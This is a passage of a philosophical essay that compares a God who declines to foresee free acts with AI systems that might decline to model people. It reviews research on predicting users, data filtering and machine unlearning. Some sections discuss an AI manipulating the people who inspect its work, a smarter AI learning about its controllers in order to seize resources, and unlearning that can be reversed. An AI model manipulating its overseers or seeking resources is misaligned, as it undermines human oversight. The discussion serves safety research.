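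Kennedy's suggestion seems right for God too, but Pentalpha sold the fryers, whereas God didn't light the fire, so we first have to ask what God would have been obliged to do if he had known. If human freedom would have justified letting Jones go ahead, then a God who didn't look has done no worse. If God would have been obliged to warn the developer, then not looking excuses him only if he had a good enough reason not to look. So if God could have ended his ignorance, it doesn't by itself explain why a good God allows evil.

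A God who *can't* foresee free acts has a better defence than one who chooses not to. Mawson imagines such a God answering the prayers of a pregnant Austrian woman by saving her unborn child, who grows up to be Adolf Hitler. Mawson objects that whether this God does any good is partly a matter of luck. That may be a reason to want a different God, but not to blame this one, who acted well on the best evidence available. A God who could have found out what the child would do if he lived, but preferred not to, couldn't claim to have acted on the best evidence available.

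Governors often adopt policies knowing that some people will die as a result, without knowing who. People who build roads know that some drivers will die on them, and we don't treat the builders as murderers. But road builders have no way to look up which drivers will die. A governor who has a list of the people a policy will kill, and chooses not to read it, needs a reason for that choice.

### People who would rather not know

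Experiments give some grounds to suspect people's reasons. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked students to choose how to divide money with an anonymous partner. In the basic version, a student could take $6 and leave the partner $1, or take $5 and leave the partner $5. In this version, 74 per cent chose the equal split.

In another version, the student still got $6 or $5, but there was an even chance that the partner's payments had been swapped, making the $6 option better for both. The student could click a button to find out for free, but 44 per cent didn't. When the partner's payments hadn't been swapped, and so matched the basic version, only about 38 per cent of students chose the equal split. Apparently, many people who would have been fair if they had known the facts chose not to find out.

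Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined the results of experiments like this one, with a total of 6,531 participants. When people could avoid the information, 40 per cent did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters gave it to them. The researchers found evidence that people wanted an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

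People may not stay ignorant only to have an excuse. Zachary Grossman, in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), varied what people had to do to stay ignorant. When they had to click to learn their partner's payments, 45 per cent stayed ignorant. When they had to click either way, 25 per cent did, and when they had to click to *avoid* learning, only 3 per cent did. So some of those who don't click may be inattentive, or may find it easier to excuse not asking than refusing to be told. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the motive more directly and found that concern for one's image does lead people to avoid information, but much less than researchers had assumed.

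Staying ignorant also partly protects people from punishment by others. In *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) let a third person punish the one who divided the money. Those third persons punished people less for causing an unfair result in wilful ignorance than for causing one knowingly. But they also punished people for staying ignorant, even when nobody suffered from it. This roughly matches the position that Kennedy's dissent leaves room for, that wilful blindness is a fault but not always as bad as knowing.

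God wouldn't gain an extra dollar by not knowing what Jones will do. He isn't inattentive, and he can't deceive himself about his motives because he can't be wrong. So these experiments give little reason to suspect God of looking for an excuse. They are much more relevant to a governor who would have to pay for a rescue if he foresaw a failure, because he saves money by not knowing and somebody else bears the loss. A company whose AI system could assess which users are in danger might be in a similar position.

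Good motives don't make ignorance harmless, however. Suppose a completely selfless student doesn't click. Whichever option she chooses, her partner is equally likely to get $5 or $1, and so gets $3 on average. If she had clicked, she could have made sure her partner got $5. Not clicking therefore costs her partner an average of $2.

### Looking only when an alarm sounds

God might not look into people's futures unless an alarm, such as Jones's petrol, suggests that a serious harm is coming. But any alarm that rings early enough to prevent a harm depends on at least a rough forecast of it. Even a smoke alarm, which reacts only to smoke already in the room, is useful because smoke is a sign that the fire may spread. So a God who waits for an alarm is still forecasting what people will do, though in less detail.

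Suppose 100 out of 100,000 officials will do something terrible next year. An alarm rings for 99 of them and for 5 per cent of the others.

| | Will do something terrible | Won't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm rings | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |

God would look at 5,094 people, of whom fewer than 2 per cent were dangerous. The alarm would also have to assess everyone else, and God would learn from its silence that an official was almost certainly safe. If God made the alarm less sensitive, it would ring for fewer innocent people but miss more of the dangerous ones.

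An alarm meant to protect libertarian freedom has to be fallible. If it couldn't be wrong, God would know from a ring that an official was going to do something terrible, and from silence that the official wasn't. He would then have infallible beliefs about all 100,000 people without having looked at any of them, and Pike's argument would apply to every one.

It is also doubtful that God should respond to the alarm by looking at the future. If foreknowledge takes away freedom, God would make Jones unfree by looking at what he will do on Saturday, in just the kind of case where we most want to hold him responsible. God could warn the developer on Wednesday without finding out anything more. A warning takes little effort, and a one-in-twenty chance of a fire is enough to justify it.

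In many drug trials, neither the patients nor the doctors treating them know who is getting the drug, because knowing might bias what they report. A separate committee sees the results as they come in and can stop the trial if too many patients in one group are dying. The doctors can stay ignorant because the committee is watching for harm. A governor could set up a committee like this, but a God who has to watch for harm himself can't.

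In Genesis, God goes to see what is happening in Sodom because he has heard an outcry against it. A God who waits for complaints or prayers doesn't have to assess anybody beforehand, because people who feel threatened do any necessary forecasting. But this protects only those who can see the danger coming. Hunt's church leader doesn't know that the authorities are about to order his arrest, so he wouldn't think to ask for help.

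The alternative is a fixed rule, such as never looking at what anyone will do. If God adopts it before there are any people, he can't be using it to hide a particular fact, the way Pentalpha did when it chose what not to tell its lawyer. Everyone can also judge the rule without knowing whom it will hurt. Hart illustrates the disadvantage with legislators who ban vehicles from a park. They may never have thought about a child's electric toy car, so they haven't decided how much peace and quiet they would give up for the child's pleasure. If they apply the rule rigidly, they settle such cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

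Hart says that legislators have this problem because they "are men, not gods". A God who doesn't know which cases will arise might still know every case that *could* arise, since that doesn't depend on what anybody freely does. Knowing them all, he could decide beforehand exactly how much evidence of arson would justify looking. But if he followed that rule on Wednesday, he would do just what he would have decided to do then anyway. The rule could only add some reassurance for other people, if he told them about it.

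A simple fixed rule is more useful to a governor, who may be tempted or mistaken and whom people may not trust. Hart's account also suggests where such a rule is safest. We can forbid killing, with a few exceptions such as self-defence, because hardly anything else about a killing outweighs the death. A governor could likewise forbid forecasts of how individual citizens will vote, because there is hardly ever a good reason to make one. It is harder to set a rule for forecasts of violence, because the danger is only sometimes great enough to justify them. If the governor forbids them all, he may end up like Mawson's policeman, and if he allows them whenever the danger seems great enough, he must again rely on an alarm.

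## Whether an AI could serve people without modelling them

A governor who forbids forecasts of how individual citizens will vote has to decide what counts as a forecast. Anyone who wants a superintelligent AI to stay ignorant of people has the same problem in a harder form. Such a system would be far better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking, and it might predict people without anybody having asked it to. A model of a person is any internal representation that a system uses to predict what a particular person will think or do. From the least detailed to the most, an AI could decline to hold:

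1. *Statistics about populations*, such as the share of planning officials who take bribes.
2. *Types of people*, such as officials who have just bought something they can't afford.
3. *A named individual's next choice*, such as whether Jones will take Saturday's bribe.
4. *A simulation of Jones* detailed enough to be a mind in its own right.

Population statistics require no information about Jones. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that estimates how different groups would answer survey questions. It can run on a laptop and was built without interviews or individual records. On new questions of a familiar kind, about 4.5 per cent of its estimated answers would have to move to another option to match the real ones, compared with 5.6 per cent if the national figure were used for every group.

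*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a system that predicts what an individual will do next on their computer. In one example, a person was switching between a cricket match and a dashboard of charts. The system predicted that they would watch the match in full screen, exit full screen, and then scroll through the charts, which is roughly what they did.

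An AI would find it hard to give up forecasts of individuals while keeping its less detailed knowledge. If it knows how often officials of a certain type take bribes, and that Jones is an official of that type, it can forecast how likely Jones is to take one. It could refrain from drawing that conclusion, but it would then be ignorant of very little.

### Reasons for an AI that doesn't model people

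In *Nonperson Predicates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, worries that an AI looking for the most accurate model of a human being might arrive at a simulation so detailed that it was a person. He compares this to astronomy, where astronomers came to predict the planets accurately by calculating, moment by moment, where simplified versions of them would be. If asked, the simulated person would say that it was conscious, for much the same reasons as the original does. The AI might also try out trillions of such models and delete each one that made a wrong prediction. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime".

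Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard he calls a nonperson predicate, a test that must return 1 for every model that is a person and may return either 1 or 0 for any other model. If it returns 0, the AI can safely run the model. A test that always returned 1 would meet this definition but would stop the AI from running any model, so a useful test must return 0 for most models that aren't people. Yudkowsky says he has no such test. One can't simply leave the problem to the AI either, because it would have to work out what makes something conscious without simulating anything conscious.

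Like a God who declines to look, this AI has to identify what to avoid before examining it. That seems possible here, because one can inspect a program's description without running the program. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggests that the AI could still reason about a forbidden model in the abstract, so the rule would forbid only certain ways of considering it.

*Behaviorist genie*, a page on the AI safety website Arbital, which Yudkowsky helped to create, proposes a much broader restriction. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviourist genie would understand material objects and technology very well, but would model minds only in ways its designers had approved. The name alludes to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without discussing what goes on inside people's heads. The restriction is meant to prevent mind crime and to stop the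 AI from deceiving or manipulating its programmers.

The designers would need a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a human, which according to the page includes modelling anything that humans have partly affected. On earth, humans have partly affected nearly everything an AI might be asked about, including road traffic and the price of bread. Hasker found the same difficulty in Hunt's spoiled sausages.

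Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave another reason in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). People learn less from inspecting an AI's work if the AI can predict what they will approve of. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the people who examine the design approve of it. Their approval is good evidence that the design is sound if the AI knew nothing about people. But if the AI had a detailed model of what people approve of, it may merely have produced a design they would like.

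Garrabrant later came to think a different argument was stronger. People might learn to look inside a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about human beings, but he doubts they could tell whether it is modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. A rule against modelling people at all would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against modelling them for bad purposes.

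Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agrees that modelling people brings an AI closer to manipulating them, but he thinks the drawbacks of avoiding such modelling are too great. People can make a system safer by judging how it reasons as well as what it produces. Their judgments inevitably contain information about them, so an AI that had to stay ignorant of people couldn't be supervised this way. Shah also doubts that the ignorance would last. A system somewhat more intelligent than us might be harmless because it knew only physics. But a vastly more intelligent one, like the God who reconsiders on Wednesday, would end its ignorance once it had a good enough reason. If it wanted more resources, for example, it could very quickly learn about the humans who controlled them.

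Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, makes a related objection in a comment on Arbital. He says that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way. He also says he would be shocked if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. The first point seems right about an AI that would manipulate people if it could. It doesn't address the worry about mind crime, because a well-meaning AI could also create a person by accident.

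Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* describes an AI that helps you by making sure you have at least a million dollars. It foresees that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you the other $250. On one view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money yourself. On another, you made none of it, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing.

Suppose you earn *x* dollars yourself. With this AI, you end up with *x* or a million, whichever is larger, so earning more makes no difference until you pass a million. An AI that gave everybody a million and then left them alone would leave you with *x* plus a million. It would give you much more money, but each dollar you earned would still add a dollar to your total. Yudkowsky thinks people reasonably want not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent", even one with good intentions.

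Unlike the AI that gives everybody the same amount, the AI that tops up your income needs to forecast it. But a top-up would make your work just as pointless without a forecast, for example if a government waited until the end of the year and then paid the difference. As one reader of the post suggests, whether your work has a point depends on what the helper would have done if you had worked more or less. Yudkowsky tentatively proposes that the AI give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to use for their own ends. People would plan around these rules, as they do around gravity, instead of appealing for exceptions. Choosing such rules would take a great deal of knowledge about people in general, but not about any particular person.

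These arguments don't all support the same restriction:

| What the restriction is for | What the AI would have to give up |
|---|---|
| Not harming simulated people | Simulations detailed enough to be minds |
| Not manipulating people | Most models of individuals, and perhaps of types |
| Keeping inspections informative | Whatever predicts what the inspectors will approve of |
| Letting people steer their own lives | Fitting its help to how each person's life will turn out |

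### How well AI predicts people now

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by further training Llama, Meta's language model, on more than ten million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They held back a tenth of the participants and tested whether Centaur could predict each of their choices from what they had done so far in the experiment.

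The researchers scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the choice the person actually made, then averaged over all the choices, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, or about 56 per cent, and specialised psychological models scored 0.56, or about 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on kinds of experiment it hadn't been trained on.

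Pirolli (2025) replies in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". That is a serious complaint for anyone trying to understand how people think, but it is mildly reassuring about mind crime, since it suggests that a system can predict people quite well without reproducing what goes on in their minds. Yudkowsky's argument, however, is about the *most* accurate model, and Centaur is far from that.

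Centaur learns mainly how people in general behave. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. The researchers then gave the transcripts and survey answers to a language model, which in the current version of the study is Claude Opus 5.5, and told it to answer as each person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the results were:

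| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing only a person's age, sex, race and so on was hardly better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency. They didn't help with the games, where the average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographics alone.

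Reports of accuracy can mislead because a system can score well without knowing anything about individuals. If most people rate something 4 out of 5, for example, a system that guesses 4 for everybody will usually be right. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and tested how well language models predict the differences between people.

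The Twin-2K-500 dataset contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), simulations of these people reach an accuracy of 71.7 per cent, which is about 87.7 per cent of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. Ahn and colleagues found that once the average answers are removed, the simulations explain only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation. Much of that variation is not noise, since 61 per cent of it remained when the same people answered the same questions about four weeks later. In all four datasets the researchers examined, including this one, guessing the average answer for everyone scored higher than the language model.

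*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where a low average error often means only that a model has guessed what people are usually like.

But the models do pick up something about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues swapped predictions between participants in another dataset, the share of variation the predictions explained fell from 4.4 per cent to almost nothing. When asked which policies a person supports, the models recovered about a quarter of that person's stable, question-specific opinions, compared with less than a hundredth on other questions. So a governor who forbids forecasts of individual votes is forbidding something that AI does comparatively well.

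These results are compatible with Park and colleagues' larger gains, which came from long interviews, a newer model, and a survey that asks mostly about attitudes. Today's systems are fairly good at predicting what a well-documented person will say about politics, and much worse at predicting what that person will do with money. If no system forecasts Jones's bribe on Saturday, that is because today's systems aren't good enough, not because anyone has chosen not to know. A superintelligence would probably do much better, because much of what today's models miss is stable. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recover 58 per cent of the question-specific part.

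### What chatbots infer about their users

A language model can learn to model people without anyone designing it to. It learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. What people write next depends on their age, education and mood, so a system that can infer these things from the text so far will predict better. Training therefore rewards it for modelling writers, and it can model a chatbot's user in the same way, since the user is also writing text.

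*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues) examines several open chatbots and reports an internal "User Model" that represents a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports similar representations in four open models, which infer demographics from clues such as a name or an occupation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions enjoying the gym and lifting heavy weights. The researchers asked the model to fill in a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life, including gender, and traced which of its artificial neurons contributed to the answer.

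The usual tool in such work is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read an attribute off a model's internal activity. Probes can be misleading. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) applied them to real conversations and found that they usually beat guessing in some layers of the models, but not by much. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until one knows two other numbers. The floor is how well one could predict the attribute from simple features of the input, such as the wording of a message. The ceiling is how well one could predict it from the whole input. The useful measure is

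(probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.7, a probe that scores 0.6 has recovered half of what a model could add, but if the floor is 0.6, the same score is no evidence that the model has worked out anything. Garg reanalysed four influential studies, whose claims include that language models represent their users' demographics. Some of the claims held up against a floor based on the input text alone, but the text largely explained others. A high probe score alone therefore doesn't show that a chatbot models its users.

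Experiments that change a model's internal activity provide better evidence. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained a decoder to identify what an assistant had inferred about a user. The decoder worked better than asking the assistant directly, and it predicted how the assistant's behaviour would change when they edited the assistant's internal activity. They warn that an assistant may infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's unfounded fears.

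A high minimum level of modelling would be a problem for people who want a chatbot to know nothing about them. If their wording reveals their age, any system that can read the message has that information, even if it hasn't inferred their age. God was in the same position with Jones's boat. Users can protect the information completely only by keeping the message from the system.

An AI could avoid human models more thoroughly if its makers never trained it on human writing. Programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against themselves, and a system could conceivably learn physics or mathematics in a similar way. Its users would have to state their problems formally, like the rules of Go. Such a system could be extremely useful, and Garrabrant thinks the possibility deserves much more attention than it gets. But it would serve people only as a calculator does, and couldn't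 take requests in ordinary language, because working out what people mean requires at least a rough idea of what they are likely to want.

### What people need an AI to know about them

Someone who asks a chatbot to explain inflation might be an economics student or a nine-year-old, and a good answer for one is useless to the other. To choose between them, the AI only needs to know roughly what kind of person is asking. It needs to know more to avoid manipulating people, because it has to recognize what would manipulate them. For example, it should know that pressing a lonely person to keep talking could be manipulative. An AI without this knowledge may do it by accident. If its makers reward it for keeping people in conversation, it can learn which replies keep them talking without representing anyone as lonely.

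Protecting children conflicts most clearly with refusing to model users. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would estimate whether users were under 18 from how they used it, and would treat them as under 18 when in doubt. It began introducing the system in January 2026. A company that refuses to estimate age has three options. It can treat every user as an adult, which exposes children to things meant for adults. It can treat every user as a child, which makes the product much less useful. Or it can demand proof of age. An identity document reveals a name and an exact date of birth, so the company would learn more about its users this way than by estimating their ages.

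To predict a user's age, an AI only has to assign the user to a type, and age is a fact about the present. A rule that forbade forecasts of what individuals will do, but allowed estimates of what they are like now, would therefore permit age prediction. But the rule would leave people about as predictable as they are to Swinburne's God, because most of the information needed to predict people is about their past and present. It would also be too strict when someone is in distress. To decide whether to suggest calling a friend or an ambulance, an assistant has to forecast what the person may do in the next hour, which the rule would forbid.

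A chatbot could instead ask users how old they are or how they feel and wait for them to answer, as Falls-Corbitt and McLain's God waits for people to reveal themselves. This would be enough for most adults most of the time, and it lets them control what information the system has about them. It works worst where the duty of care is strongest, because children lie about their age and people in serious trouble may not be able to describe it.

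Choi and colleagues' example of the frightened user shows that modelling can also hurt the people it ought to protect. But the same inference, that a user is prone to unfounded fears, would greatly help an assistant answer more carefully. This is a reason to restrict how a system uses its models of people rather than to forbid it from having them.

### Forbidding the model or forbidding its use

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two incentives that an AI's goal can create. The AI has an incentive to *observe* something if the information would help it choose better, and an incentive to *control* something if changing it would bring a higher reward. The behaviourist genie is supposed to do without the observation. One could instead let the system observe people but remove its incentive to change them.

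Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want it to be like and easy to harm it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. An ordinary AI agent gives each action *a* the value

E[ U(*S* under *a*, *Z* under *a*) ],

where E means the expected value, U is the total reward, *Z* is the delicate part of the world and *S* is the rest. A path-specific objective replaces this, roughly, with

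E[ U(*S* under *a*, *Z* under a default action) ].

The agent then evaluates every action as if people's beliefs would develop as they would have under the default. Changing those beliefs can't raise its score, so it has no reason to try.

Suppose a news app is designed to get as many clicks as possible over two days. A reader will click on balanced articles with probability 0.5 each day, for an expected total of 1 click. The reader will click on alarming articles with probability 0.4 today, but seeing them creates a taste for more, which raises the probability to 0.9 tomorrow. An ordinary agent expects 1.3 clicks from alarming articles, so it shows those. An agent that has to assume the reader's tastes will stay the same expects only 0.8 clicks from them, so it shows the balanced ones.

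If the reader starts out slightly keener on alarming articles, and will click on them today with a probability of 0.6, the articles are worth 1.2 clicks even with tastes held fixed. The agent therefore shows them, and the reader's tastes change anyway. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. In their simulation of a recommendation system, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. But some drift occurred even when the system chose articles at random.

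The method doesn't require the AI to be ignorant, and it may require more modelling than before. To evaluate an action properly, the agent has to forecast how people's beliefs would have developed under the default. A cruder version freezes the beliefs at their present state, but it still needs a record of them. Farquhar and colleagues note that psychological states can be hard to observe.

A path-specific objective also fits badly with duties of care. In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short way, which runs along a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way and gets 1. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way and collects 10, and its objective gives it no reason to help the person out of the water.

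The same would be true of an assistant and a frightened user. If its designers treat the user's fear as delicate, the assistant has no incentive to reduce it. If they don't, it has an incentive to reduce the fear by any means that works, including false reassurance. The designers would have to permit some ways of affecting the user, such as giving accurate information, and exclude others. Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question, and here the designers would have to answer it for each way of influencing the user.

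Checking that a system doesn't use certain information is also difficult. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examined how language models respond to requests that end with a man's or a woman's name. The name had no effect on the replies, even though a probe could read its gender from the model's internal activity with up to 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So a model can apparently hold information about a user without using it. But the style of the request, which tends to differ between men and women, did affect the replies. Someone who tested only the effect of the name would have missed that the system still treated men and women differently.

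In the divine case, restraint in using knowledge was nearly as good as ignorance, because a perfectly good God wouldn't misuse what he knew. We can't be sure of that with an AI, because its makers may have given it the wrong goals without realising, and somebody else may later take control of it or retrain it. Whoever did so could use its detailed model of Jones for any purpose. A ban on holding such models gives protection that doesn't depend on anybody's motives, and this is the best argument for accepting the ban's drawbacks.

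How much usefulness an AI would lose by not modelling people depends on which kinds of model it gives up. It would lose little by not running simulations that might be people, if cruder models predict nearly as well, and no duty of care seems to require such simulations. It would lose more by not making forecasts about named individuals, but forbidding them makes sense as a general rule with exceptions for emergencies. Without types of people and population statistics, it would lose most of what makes it useful to people, and it would still learn much the same things from their messages.

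For the exceptions, designers could borrow Ahmed and Salow's idea of letting a machine direct the relief convoy without telling the official where it is going. A separate system could estimate a user's age and pass on only whether the user is under 18, so the chatbot would act on the estimate without receiving the evidence behind it. This works for evidence that the chatbot never sees, such as the times of day at which someone uses the service. It doesn't work for anything the conversation itself reveals, because a chatbot that has learned from human writing can draw those conclusions without help. Its makers would have to remove that ability to prevent this.

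## Removing knowledge from an AI and showing that it is gone

The makers of an AI could keep it ignorant of Jones at four points. They could decline to collect his records, or collect them but leave them out of training. They could train the system on the records and then try to remove what it learned, which researchers call machine unlearning. Or they could leave the knowledge in place and stop the system from running a forecast.

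The later developers act, the less they leave out. An AI that has all the information relevant to Saturday's bribe but doesn't draw the conclusion is hardly more ignorant than Swinburne's God. Not collecting the information would be surest, but developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web. If a newspaper has written about Jones, the article is probably in there, even if nobody was looking for facts about him. Most research is therefore about leaving information out of training or removing it afterwards.

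### Leaving it out of the training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent language models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program first checked every document against a list of keywords, and the roughly 92 per cent with too few matches went straight into the training set. The researchers could then use a small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to select which of the remaining documents to drop. In the strictest version, they skipped this step and dropped all of those documents. Filtering with both steps took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

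The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a stricter test, they also scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter test, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

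Anyone with a copy of a model can train it further, so the researchers also checked whether the ignorance would last. They trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose protections were added after training.

Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored none of the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on a chosen topic. Those articles can't have taught the model the biology, so circuit-breaking must have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

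However, the filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Similarly, an AI that had learned nothing about Jones could still forecast what he will do from a page of notes about him. Circuit-breaking made it harder for models to use such passages, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. No combination they tested remained effective when a model had both further training and the passage.

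Removing whole documents from the training data discards useful text, since an article may contain only one unwanted sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

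These models could still recognise medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained them to decline such questions, and those that had never seen the medical tokens did so about twice as often as an unfiltered model, while still answering other questions. But they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. So a system can identify a broad subject it knows nothing about, which is roughly what an agent needs to choose what not to know. It may not be able to make finer distinctions within that subject, however.

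In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second defence. They filtered out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during training, used some of them to push the model *away* from predicting medical text. They measured how much further training on medical papers each model needed before it predicted new ones as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about a billion parameters, the results were:

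| How the researchers kept the model ignorant | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression during training raised the requirement about twentyfold, but only threefold in the smallest models, so it seems to work better as models grow. The 2.09 million tokens required is still only about a ten-thousandth of what the model had trained on, roughly the length of a few hundred research papers.

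This looks much less durable than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about their contents. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller, so they had less to learn before catching up. In both studies, ignorance that began in training was harder to undo than ignorance added later.

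None of these studies tried to filter out knowledge of how people behave, and filtering might not work as well for that. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from training data doesn't reliably stop a model from being toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that a model can show without precise knowledge. Filtering might therefore keep an AI from learning Jones's bank balance, which is a precise fact. It could hardly keep the AI from learning that people who buy boats they can't afford tend to need money, because a model could pick that up from novels, court reports or advice columns.

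### Taking it out afterwards

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to make its training text more probable. The simplest kind of unlearning adjusts them to make the text to be forgotten less probable, usually alongside ordinary training on other text so that the model keeps its other abilities. Other methods train the model to prefer different answers, or steer its internal activity on the topic towards random values.

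All of these are attempts to imitate a model that was never trained on the text. Retraining from scratch without the text produces such a model exactly, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reduce the cost. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their answers. If Jones withdraws his data, the developer has to retrain only the model that used it.

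The methods that need less computation seem mostly to suppress knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied several of them to a six-billion-parameter model. One method reduced its accuracy on the targeted text from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the setting. Training the model on that text for one more pass raised its accuracy to about 77 per cent. This alone proves little, because the model could have relearned the material from the text. But the researchers also found that the model's internal representations were largely intact, and that its accuracy rose with training on unrelated text too, though more slowly.

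They sorted the outcomes by whether the forgetting was reversible and whether it damaged the model's other abilities. Reversible forgetting was common, with and without such damage, and so was permanent forgetting that ruined the model's other abilities. People want unlearning to remove only the target knowledge, and to remove it permanently, but the researchers found just one case that seemed to achieve this.

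Even permanently removing a fact from a model may not be enough, because the model may retain other facts that imply it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that had apparently unlearned that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto, but retained the facts that Oxford Properties owns a second company and that this company owns the building. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model has deeply unlearned a fact only if it can't be deduced from the facts that remain. God would face the same difficulty if he gave up knowing that a lawn will be mowed but still knew that the grass will be freshly cut on Sunday.

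To meet this standard, one has to work backwards from the unwanted fact to whatever supports it, and remove enough of that support to block every route to the fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) takes this approach. For Jones's bribe, the supports would include his earlier bribes, the boat, his salary and what people in general do when they are short of money. That general knowledge also supports many harmless conclusions, so removing it would do a lot of damage.

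*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", and adds that a model may keep an ability it gained from data it can no longer reproduce. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model might refuse to repeat any of the solutions and still be better at mathematics than it was before it was trained on them. Similarly, an AI trained on the private files of a thousand officials could forget every name and remain very good at predicting what officials will do.

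### What a system can work out for itself

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn something that none of its training documents stated. They trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on thousands of statements about how far various cities are from a place labelled City 50337. All of those cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not identify the place from a nearby city. After training, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, and it could answer questions about the country and its food. It did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances in its prompt.

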